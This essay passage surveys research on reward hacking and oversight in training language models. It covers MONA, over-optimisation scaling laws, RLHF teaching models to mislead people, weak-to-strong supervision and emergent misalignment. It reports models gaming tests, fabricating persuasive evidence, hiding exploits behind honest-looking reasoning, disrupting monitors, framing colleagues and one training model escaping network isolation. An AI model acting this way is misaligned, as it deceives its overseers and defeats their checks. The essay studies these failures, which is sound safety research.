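Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this in *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* (2025). If *r_t* is the reward at step *t* and the task ends at step *T*, ordinary RL (without discounting) reinforces the action at step *t* according to

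$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, *a_t*:

$$r_t + a_t$$

The approval is the overseer's judgement, when the model takes a step, of how useful that step will be later. Training never rewards the model for the actual outcome. A step that secretly prepares an exploit therefore earns no reward from the exploit's success, so the model has to make each step look worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

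Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote unit tests and then a program, and earned reward if the program passed the tests. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, a judge assessed the tests on their own merits, and the model did not learn to make them too easy. In the second, a model reviewing loan applications could pass hidden information about applicants' nationality to its own later decision. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, but with MONA it pushed in only one. Farquhar and colleagues reported that MONA prevented the multi-step exploits even though the overseer could not detect them and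 had no more information than in ordinary RL.

These are toy problems, and two of them have only two steps. MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step, so a model can still earn approval by flattering the overseer in a single answer.

The drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by RL on the outcomes of games, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. A program that needed a commentator's approval for each move would probably have learned to avoid it. This drawback grows as the model's judgement surpasses the overseer's by more, which is also when overseers most need protection from plans they don't understand.

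Leike had described a similar trade-off in his interview with Filan. People would rate each step of a proof, or say whether a research direction looked promising, without waiting to see how the project ended. He thought it very unclear whether this could compete in the long run with RL on final results. Researchers call the ability lost by using a safer method the alignment tax. Leike was willing to accept that loss for an automated alignment researcher, which only has to be useful and does not compete in a market. A company selling a chatbot or a coding agent can less easily accept it.

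Rating individual steps can cause another problem if the steps include the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. If it also affects the reward, the model may learn to write whatever scores well, and the signs may disappear. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought, but in 2026 it reported that it had accidentally done so in some RL runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in its ability to monitor them, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. MONA fits OpenAI's policy if overseers approve only the actions, but then they have less information to judge them by.

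### What developers did in 2026

The leading developers have kept using RL and added more checks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The next month, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It held back its largest planned RL run for longer to gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company paused its higher-risk RL environments.

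On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

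Some of the proposals deal with flawed ratings. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to search their training data for exploitable tasks, by hand and with AI agents, and to adjust graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Other proposals concern who decides whether training goes ahead. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissenting report on each safety case. The senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, could each veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

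These practices answer part of Dearnaley's argument. He treats a flaw in the rater as something the model will find and exploit, but a developer who sees this happening can stop the run, repair the rater and restart from an earlier copy of the model. The rater doesn't have to be flawless if people catch its failures early enough. However, OpenAI itself has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The Greek outlet also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it went far beyond what they can understand.

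OpenAI conceded more broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that during training it therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. After the Hugging Face break-in, it restructured its research systems to cut models in training off from the live internet. Even so, on September 20 a model in training got past the network isolation through a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

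The incident points to a danger of online RL that has little to do with raters. To learn from its own actions, an agent has to act during training, with tools and sometimes on real computers. Supervised training on fixed text gives it no opportunity to act. Sandboxing can reduce the danger, but developers have to keep the sandbox secure against increasingly capable models.

Anthropic's position is closer to Dearnaley's, since it trains Claude on documents about good behaviour, but it describes these methods as "not a replacement for good RL training". Its researchers do not believe that the documents would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it. They say that fully aligning a frontier model will take further methods, such as a way to ensure that rewards agree with Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. This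 supports the critics' view that the reward problem remains unsolved, and it means that good supervised training does not make bad rewards safe.

The same research includes an example of a poor rater. Anthropic's researchers tried to reduce misconduct in agent tests by finetuning a model on examples of good conduct. The training helped even less when they picked the examples with the reward model they used for RLHF than when they used another language model. They believe the reward model was badly calibrated about good conduct in those situations. Nobody had trained a model to exploit the reward model in this experiment. Developers can correct errors like this with better examples if they know what good conduct would be.

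## The case that avoiding reinforcement learning leaves the danger in place

Some of Dearnaley's critics doubt that the choice of alignment method matters as much as Dearnaley and the defenders of RL think. Steven Byrnes agrees with Dearnaley that RL is more dangerous than pretraining, but doubts that anyone can build the most capable systems without it. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, thinks supervised training can teach the same bad lessons as RL, and that an agent's values may change after training anyway. Others point out that good behaviour on the training data does not determine what a model will do in new situations.

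### If the most capable systems need RL

In May 2025, while arguing with Dearnaley in the comments under Dearnaley's post, Byrnes said he expected developers to keep trying until they had a system that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. The models of the time could not do this, and he was not worried about them. He expected a system that could do it to depend on RL. If it does, a plan to avoid RL is a plan not to build such systems. People may favour that, but Byrnes thought it misleading to call it a solution to alignment.

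Byrnes argued that Dearnaley's labelling recipe does not help here, because nobody has episodes of an untried kind of business to label. He also argued that some RL does not work by rating finished attempts. Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded, so he cannot have learned the job from rewards for founding millions of others. In Byrnes's view, the brain rates each idea as motivating or not, and a person learns to have better ideas over a lifetime of perhaps a billion of them. People could not label an AI's ideas this way, because there would be too many and outsiders could not interpret them.

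Dearnaley then imagined a transcript of everything a successful founder thought, wrote and did over several years. RL could use it by rewarding funding rounds and good hires. Supervised training could use it too, with labels on the passages where the founder behaved less well than an AI should, and comments on what would have been better. Byrnes replied that nobody could make such a transcript, because people have too many thoughts to write down and mostly don't think in English. Dearnaley agreed, but said RL would need something equally impractical, a realistic simulation of a company with its staff, customers and competitors. He expected developers to build an adviser to chief executives first and collect data from its work, or to train a model capable enough to generalise from easier tasks.

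Neither route clearly avoids RL. An adviser's records would mostly show how existing companies work, and developers might well use RL to teach the easier tasks.

Looking for a cleaner example, Byrnes invented a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and asked how a small team could build a superhuman player with a few person-years of work. The only method he could think of was the one DeepMind used for AlphaZero, which learned by RL from games against itself. Another commenter thought it would be easy to adapt an older chess engine. These engines search through possible moves and score the resulting positions by hand-written rules, so a programmer could edit the rules for the two pieces and lower their values, say from 5 points to 3.5 for a rook and from 3 to 2.5 for a bishop. Byrnes conceded that this would probably work and said he should have chosen a variant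 of Go. Go is a better example because programmers never found hand-written rules that scored its positions well enough for a program to beat top professionals.

Dearnaley objected that no move in Go is aligned or misaligned, and suggested a game with moral choices. But Byrnes's claim was about capability, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what it means for alignment. Dearnaley then narrowed his own claim to using RL to align an unaligned model smarter than us. He allowed that RL makes some things easier, but was unsure whether it was ever strictly necessary.

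The narrower claim could be true even if Byrnes is right, but it no longer supports Dearnaley's advice to another commenter, "just don't use reinforcement learning, at all". If developers need RL for capability, Dearnaley's worry about flawed ratings still applies, and they also have to find out whether that RL undoes their earlier alignment training.

Byrnes gave a fuller version of his case in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks current models are mostly nice because pretraining turns text by people directly into behaviour, and people who act kindly in such text are seldom plotting something. To show how much pretraining contributes, he made up probabilities that a model solves a hard mathematical problem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RLHF and 30 percent after RLVR. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten of improvement, although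 a user would mostly notice the final jump from 1 to 30 percent. As long as pretraining contributes such a large share, RL mainly selects among behaviours that the model learned from people. But RLVR rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects it to favour ruthlessness along with competence. He thinks developers can reduce this ruthlessness, for example by fixing faulty training tasks, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

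Byrnes also argues, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), that imitation has a limit. He imagines a language model that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million training steps. The language model's parameters stay fixed once its own training ends. To imitate the learner, rather than a player of a given skill, it would have to match the other program's improvement without changing its parameters, although the other program improved by changing its own a million times. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a model can imitate someone who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, but not the years of learning that lead a person to a field nobody has written about.

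Commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra from the training data and then give the finished model textbooks on the subject. He predicted that the model could not build on them, because it would find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment, and one commenter thought RL might teach a model to write notes it could use.

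Even if Byrnes is right, his argument shows only that such a system must keep changing its parameters, which it could do without RL. A developer could have a model work something out, save the result as text and train the model further on that text with supervised learning. But someone or something would have to decide which results to save, and over many rounds those decisions would shape the model much as ratings do.

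### The same lesson from examples

Herd makes a similar point about alignment in a comment under the 2025 post. A model trained on examples of answers that people like may learn to agree with people and flatter them, just as it might if RL rewarded it for their approval. Herd recalled a technical post showing that the two methods are equivalent in important ways when developers use them for the same purpose, but he could not find it.

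The mathematics is short. SFT is the RL update with every advantage set to 1, and *GFT* (2026) goes further by rewriting it as online RL. For a demonstrated answer *y\**, the update is

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The fraction acts as the reward. It is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one, and for that answer it grows as the answer's probability under the model falls. The larger reward exactly offsets the rarity that keeps ordinary RL from reinforcing unlikely answers, so SFT can teach an answer that the model would never have produced on its own.

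How similar the results are depends on how developers choose the examples. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and raters approve 80 percent of these but 40 percent of the others. If developers finetune the model on only the approved answers, two thirds of its new answers will be flattering. Dearnaley's recipe gives the same fraction when someone asks for text labelled good. If RL instead uses the approval rates as scores, with β = 0.1, 98 percent of the optimal policy's answers are flattering.

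So Herd is right that both methods push in the same direction, but a single pass over fixed data pushes much less. Repeating the process removes most of that difference. If the developers generate new answers and filter them again, the share of flattery rises to 80 percent, then 89, and passes 98 after six rounds. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that leaving out negative examples makes training stable and keeps the model closer to its data, but also limits how much the model can improve before developers need new samples. The restraint that Dearnaley values therefore hinders anyone who wants the inventive founder.

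Another commenter gave a hypothetical example of how selection could be dangerous without any RL. An enormous computer plays every program that fits in a gigabyte against every other at Go and deletes the losers. A surviving program might play perfectly only because it had worked out that this would get it selected, and then choose between equally good moves to influence the people watching. No developer could come close to doing this, but the example suggests that the danger comes from selecting on results rather than from a particular algorithm.

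Developers can reduce the flattery by choosing examples for accuracy instead of approval, and they can make the same change to the ratings in RL. Herd's objection is therefore mainly a warning about the standard developers use to choose examples or give ratings. Researchers have also seen supervised finetuning spread bad behaviour well beyond its examples.

### Values that change after training

Herd's other objection would apply even if the initial training worked perfectly. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he argues that agents will need to remember what they learn on the job, and that some of this knowledge will change how they apply their values. A child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might similarly conclude that some animals or AIs count as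 people, and start treating its users' requests very differently.

An agent might also reach such a conclusion by reasoning about its goals, as Herd describes in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). An agent on a long task often has to work out what a subtask is for. This eventually leads back to the user's request, and the agent may then consider why it follows requests at all. It might imagine situations far outside its training, such as being in charge of the world, and could decide that its goal really is to follow instructions, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. Herd thinks a model with good values may well reason its way to good goals, and might even protect them from later change, but he considers the outcome very hard to predict. By September 2025 he had found no experiments that tested this directly.

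*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents that had a memory of past successes and failures, in one version written by hand. None of the models acted unsafely in this test without memory, but unsafe behaviour appeared when they had it. Some agents also relied on simple shortcuts that had coincided with success in earlier tasks. This form of reward hacking needs no change to the model's parameters, so keeping RL out of training would not prevent it. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned agents quickly drifted toward misaligned behaviour as they adapted to what had worked before, and that RL-based alignment gave only limited protection. The researchers constructed these test settings, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents drift.

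Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* takes up Herd's concern and warns that an AI that schemes only occasionally could become a consistent schemer through its long-term memories. It judges some of the possible countermeasures fairly easy to implement. Developers who choose supervised training as the safer method therefore still have to watch what their agents learn later, although this risk is not a reason to prefer RL.

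### Behaviour in new situations

Dearnaley concedes that different goals can fit the same training data, and several commenters thought this more serious than he did. Let A and B be two goals a model might have learned from data *D*. Bayes' rule gives their relative odds:

$$\frac{P(A\,|\,D)}{P(B\,|\,D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\,|\,A)}{P(D\,|\,B)}$$

If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every example, the last factor is 1, and a million more examples of the same kind won't change the odds. One commenter suggested that this could be true of genuinely acting on human values and producing the nice, safe-looking text that a person might write. Another pointed out that a weak model has few options, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with more. Training is only roughly Bayesian, but a model that copies the examples more accurately could still have either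 goal.

Dearnaley replies that alignment training does not have to teach human values from scratch. Pretraining has already given the model a detailed understanding of them, so later training only has to point to that understanding and get the model to act on it. He cites Constitutional AI as evidence that a pointer of a few sentences can work quite well. This makes the task much smaller, but a capable model also understands what people approve of and what merely looks kind, and a pointer might pick out one of those instead. Dearnaley accepts that a pointer can be imperfect.

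He suggests teaching the model to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. The pretraining data could repeatedly explain that an AI should assume an unfamiliar action is harmful until it has evidence otherwise, and could show other AIs behaving this way. This would help when the model recognises that a situation is unfamiliar, but a commenter described a harmful action that looks familiar. An email urging a politician to act on climate change may be harmless from an AI of human ability. An AI that can foresee the indirect effects might send the same email knowing that it would put the politician off the subject or distract them from regulating AI. Caution also conflicts with the demand for invention, since a business that nobody has tried is unfamiliar.

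Dearnaley plans to begin with research assistants of roughly human ability, and thinks a failure at that level might not be disastrous. This is a reasonable way to gain time, but the objection still applies to the assistants' smarter successors. A commenter noted that acting like an aligned human-level system is different from acting like an aligned superintelligence, and that whatever makes the model more capable may also change its alignment.

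### Five disputed questions

Dearnaley, the defenders of RL and the critics in this section disagree on five questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. Can a rater that is less capable than the model give ratings that the model does not learn to exploit?
2. Does online RL carry a greater risk of over-optimisation than offline training?
3. Does accepting any answer that is good enough, instead of seeking the highest score, prevent over-optimisation?
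4. How much misbehaviour does supervised alignment training remove, including in situations that its examples leave out?
5. Can developers build the most capable models without RL, and if they can't, does earlier alignment survive it?

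## Can a weaker rater withstand a stronger learner?

Researchers can measure whether a model exploits a weak rater if they also have a better judge that is not used in training. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model as the better judge. Their 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, still provides the basic method and the curves that later researchers try to explain.

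### How true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller models, using either RL without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold scores throughout.

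The small model's scores kept climbing. The gold scores climbed too, but later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold reward follows these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The researchers fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each method. (This β has nothing to do with the KL weight in the RL objective.) A higher α means that optimisation brings more true reward at first, and a higher β means that the returns turn negative sooner. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning points:

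$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, true reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5. A developer would have to sample about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach that peak. Losing the whole gain would require *d* = 5, or about 200 billion answers per prompt, so a developer is unlikely to do it by accident.

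RL does not slow down in this way. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the steps. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again only for illustration, true reward peaks at 1.8 when *d* = 4.5 and is back to zero at *d* = 12.2. If a run peaked after 1,000 steps, all its gains would be gone by about step 2,700. RL's best gold score was still higher than that of best-of-n.

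Larger raters withstood more optimization. In the RL runs, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because β appears in an exponent, a small change in its value has a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in true reward out to *d* = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

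One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten answers. Given a hundred, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which it scored far above the sponge, though the gold model scored it far below. Given 30,000, it picked a wrong answer about potholes, which the gold model also scored above the sponge. The gold model is therefore only a stand-in for the truth, and the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models.

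The effect of policy size matters most to the dispute over smarter models. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the 12-million-parameter reward model, so the learners were 100 and 500 times the size of their rater. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, whereas the larger policy's should have peaked earlier if more capable learners find a rater's flaws sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both policies. The larger policy gained less from training, but only because it started with better answers.

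This supports the defenders of RL, but it comes from only two policy sizes, and the researchers considered both too weak to produce adversarial Goodhart.

Developers can also replace the rater during training by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that spreading the same distance *d* over *k* such rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the true reward. The peak then comes at *k* times the distance and is *k* times as high. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. This requires overseers to judge the answers in the tenth round as accurately as those in the first, which they can't do if the model has become smarter than they are.

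The same kind of curve fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### How much optimisation the ratings can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average improvement in true quality cannot exceed

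$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the answers, and *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the data contains no information about answers that were never compared. For large *N*, the best of *N* random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln *N*) above the average. Setting *N* = 2*pM* gives the ceiling, which applies to any method of training a reward model.

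The logarithm makes extra data less and less useful. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (*p* = 1), a thousand comparisons would support an improvement of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million would support at most 5.4. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 38 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow only about as fast as ln(*pM*). Any more divergence risks over-optimisation with no prospect of further gain.

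They then tested the formula in an experiment like Gao's, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm shape accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, and it still fit when they added random errors to the labels.

The theory covers only random errors, however. If overseers consistently prefer persuasive wrong answers, the improvement it promises is an improvement in persuasiveness.

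### When people are the raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL teaches models to persuade people of wrong answers. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

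The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chat models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest unit tests for each problem. This reward imitates how participants in a pilot study had checked programs, and it agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other.

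Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RL. The researchers already knew the right answers from readers without a time limit and from full sets of unit tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RL | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RL |
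|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RL, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the specialised reward model, readers ended up doing worse than chance. Reduced effort doesn't explain these results, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after RL, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RL and tested them more.

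Before RL, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. After RL, its arguments were consistent, and it made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Programs also became harder to read after RL, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on a few tests of their own. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, although the model had never seen them. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests. A program from before RL passed 58 percent, even though it had failed the student's first test.

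Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed ratings caused the problem, and RL worked as intended when the ratings were accurate. But like RLVR, this remedy requires a program that can check the result.

The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing at which programs from Wen's RL-trained model were flawed. Probes had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. The new result weakens the hope that access to a model's internal workings will make up for weak raters, though it concerns one probing method on one fairly small model.

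The models in this study were not smarter than people in general. Readers without a time limit had answered the same questions correctly, so the overseers were weaker mainly because they were in a hurry. But ordinary human feedback has the same weakness, since many people who compare chat models online spend only about a minute doing so. The study shows that RL can train a model to exploit hurried human raters without anyone intending it, even when the model is far less capable than its overseers.

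### Weak teachers and automated researchers

A different line of research asks whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from a weak teacher. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. They called the effect they were looking for weak-to-strong generalisation, and measured it by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

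$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 90 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. The students usually did better than their teachers. A strong model already knows much about the task from pretraining, and it can learn from the teacher's labels which part of that knowledge to use, even if many of the labels are wrong. The results were weaker when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, as a reward model does.

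In this method the weak teacher labels a fixed set of examples. The student isn't rewarded for finding new outputs that the teacher overrates, so the method's success doesn't show that the same teacher could act as the rater in online RL. It does suggest a way around Dearnaley's argument. Developers could finetune a copy of the strong model on weak labels and use it as the rater, which would then be about as capable as the learner. But training a rater is the kind of task where the method worked least well.

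Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game in which an overseer tries to catch a stronger model that is, for example, hiding a flaw in code or defending a false answer in a debate. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, under which a player who is 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven. The overseer's chances fell as the stronger model's lead grew, but how fast they fell depended on the game.

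They also examined chains in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is roughly how Leike hoped to use automated alignment researchers. A chain narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but adds places where oversight can fail. If each link independently had a 95 percent chance of holding, a chain of ten links would hold about 60 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have Claude models research how to oversee models smarter than people. The agents proposed and tested ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven. Computing this score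 requires knowing the correct labels, so the agents had a reliable measure of progress that the overseers of a smarter system would not have.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score from a separate program. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

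The scoring is a good example of how to make a rater hard to exploit. For each failure, the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid a further benchmark from them entirely, using the operating system to block access. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

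With the full set of benchmarks, the best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is uneven because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the samples were too small for the capability check to reject the methods.

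In most of these experiments, a strong model trained weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, using Claude Sonnet 5 to prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Opus scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72 percent scored by the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The dataset that produced the 65 percent score had only about 2,400 examples.

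Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a weaker system aligning a stronger one, but the capability gap was tiny. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Opus had already received some supervised training related to alignment. The result also depends on whether the audit used the right standard for good behaviour.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an automated researcher more interested in its score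 could tamper with the scoring. Its overseers would then have the same problem with it as with the model it was supposed to align.

### What exploiting a reward does to the rest of the model

Cheating on coding tests is a nuisance, but it would be much more serious if learning to cheat also made a model less trustworthy elsewhere. Anthropic reported such an effect in 2025. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models that learned to exploit Anthropic's coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this on Claude, so the three researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), repeated the experiment with open models.

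The researchers had two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS solve programming problems in an environment with three deliberate weaknesses, each of which let a program get credit without solving the problem. In one version, they described the weaknesses in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first finetuned the model on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the weaknesses, such as invented news articles and blog posts, and then ran RL without mentioning the weaknesses. A third version accidentally combined the two.

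All four models learned to reward hack when the instructions described the weaknesses, even though the models were asked not to use them. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to reward hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table gives the rates for the runs that Golechha and colleagues list, which for the first version are only those with the most serious misbehaviour. The average covers all the misalignment tests, and the last two columns show the tests that contributed most to it.

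| How the model knew of the weaknesses | Model | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 7B | 4.0–4.3% | 18% | 1–2% |
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Instructions | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% | 4–10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% | 9–15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 10.1–14.8% | 44–71% | 2–3% |
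| Both | Olmo 32B | 5.6% | 16% | 3% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |

The highest figures may overstate the effect of reward hacking. Part of the increase for Olmo 7B may have another cause, because a control model that went through the same RL without the weaknesses also misbehaved more. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed in the first version and became significantly better behaved in the third. So reward hacking can come with broader misalignment in models other than Claude, but it doesn't always, and nobody yet knows why.

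RL was not the only cause, since the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any RL. Golechha and colleagues also finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code without RL, and its average misalignment rose by about 4 percentage points. This supports Herd's view that supervised training can teach some of the same bad lessons as RL.

In the same experiment, the models learned reward hacking faster with a weaker KL penalty, but they still learned it in most of the runs that had a penalty. With the stronger penalty, they more often wrote reasoning that looked like an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted the exploit anyway. This may be because the reasoning makes up most of the text, so the penalty keeps it close to what the reference model would have written, while a short exploit at the end adds little to the KL divergence. If so, the penalty would hide the cheating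 from anyone who monitors the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw this effect in only a few runs and don't claim that it holds generally.

The researchers think the hidden cheating may also explain why some models showed little wider misalignment, since a model that does not reason about an exploit may have learned it more as a habit. The overseers were never at a disadvantage in this experiment, because they built the weaknesses themselves and could see every time a model used one.

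### Cheating by frontier models

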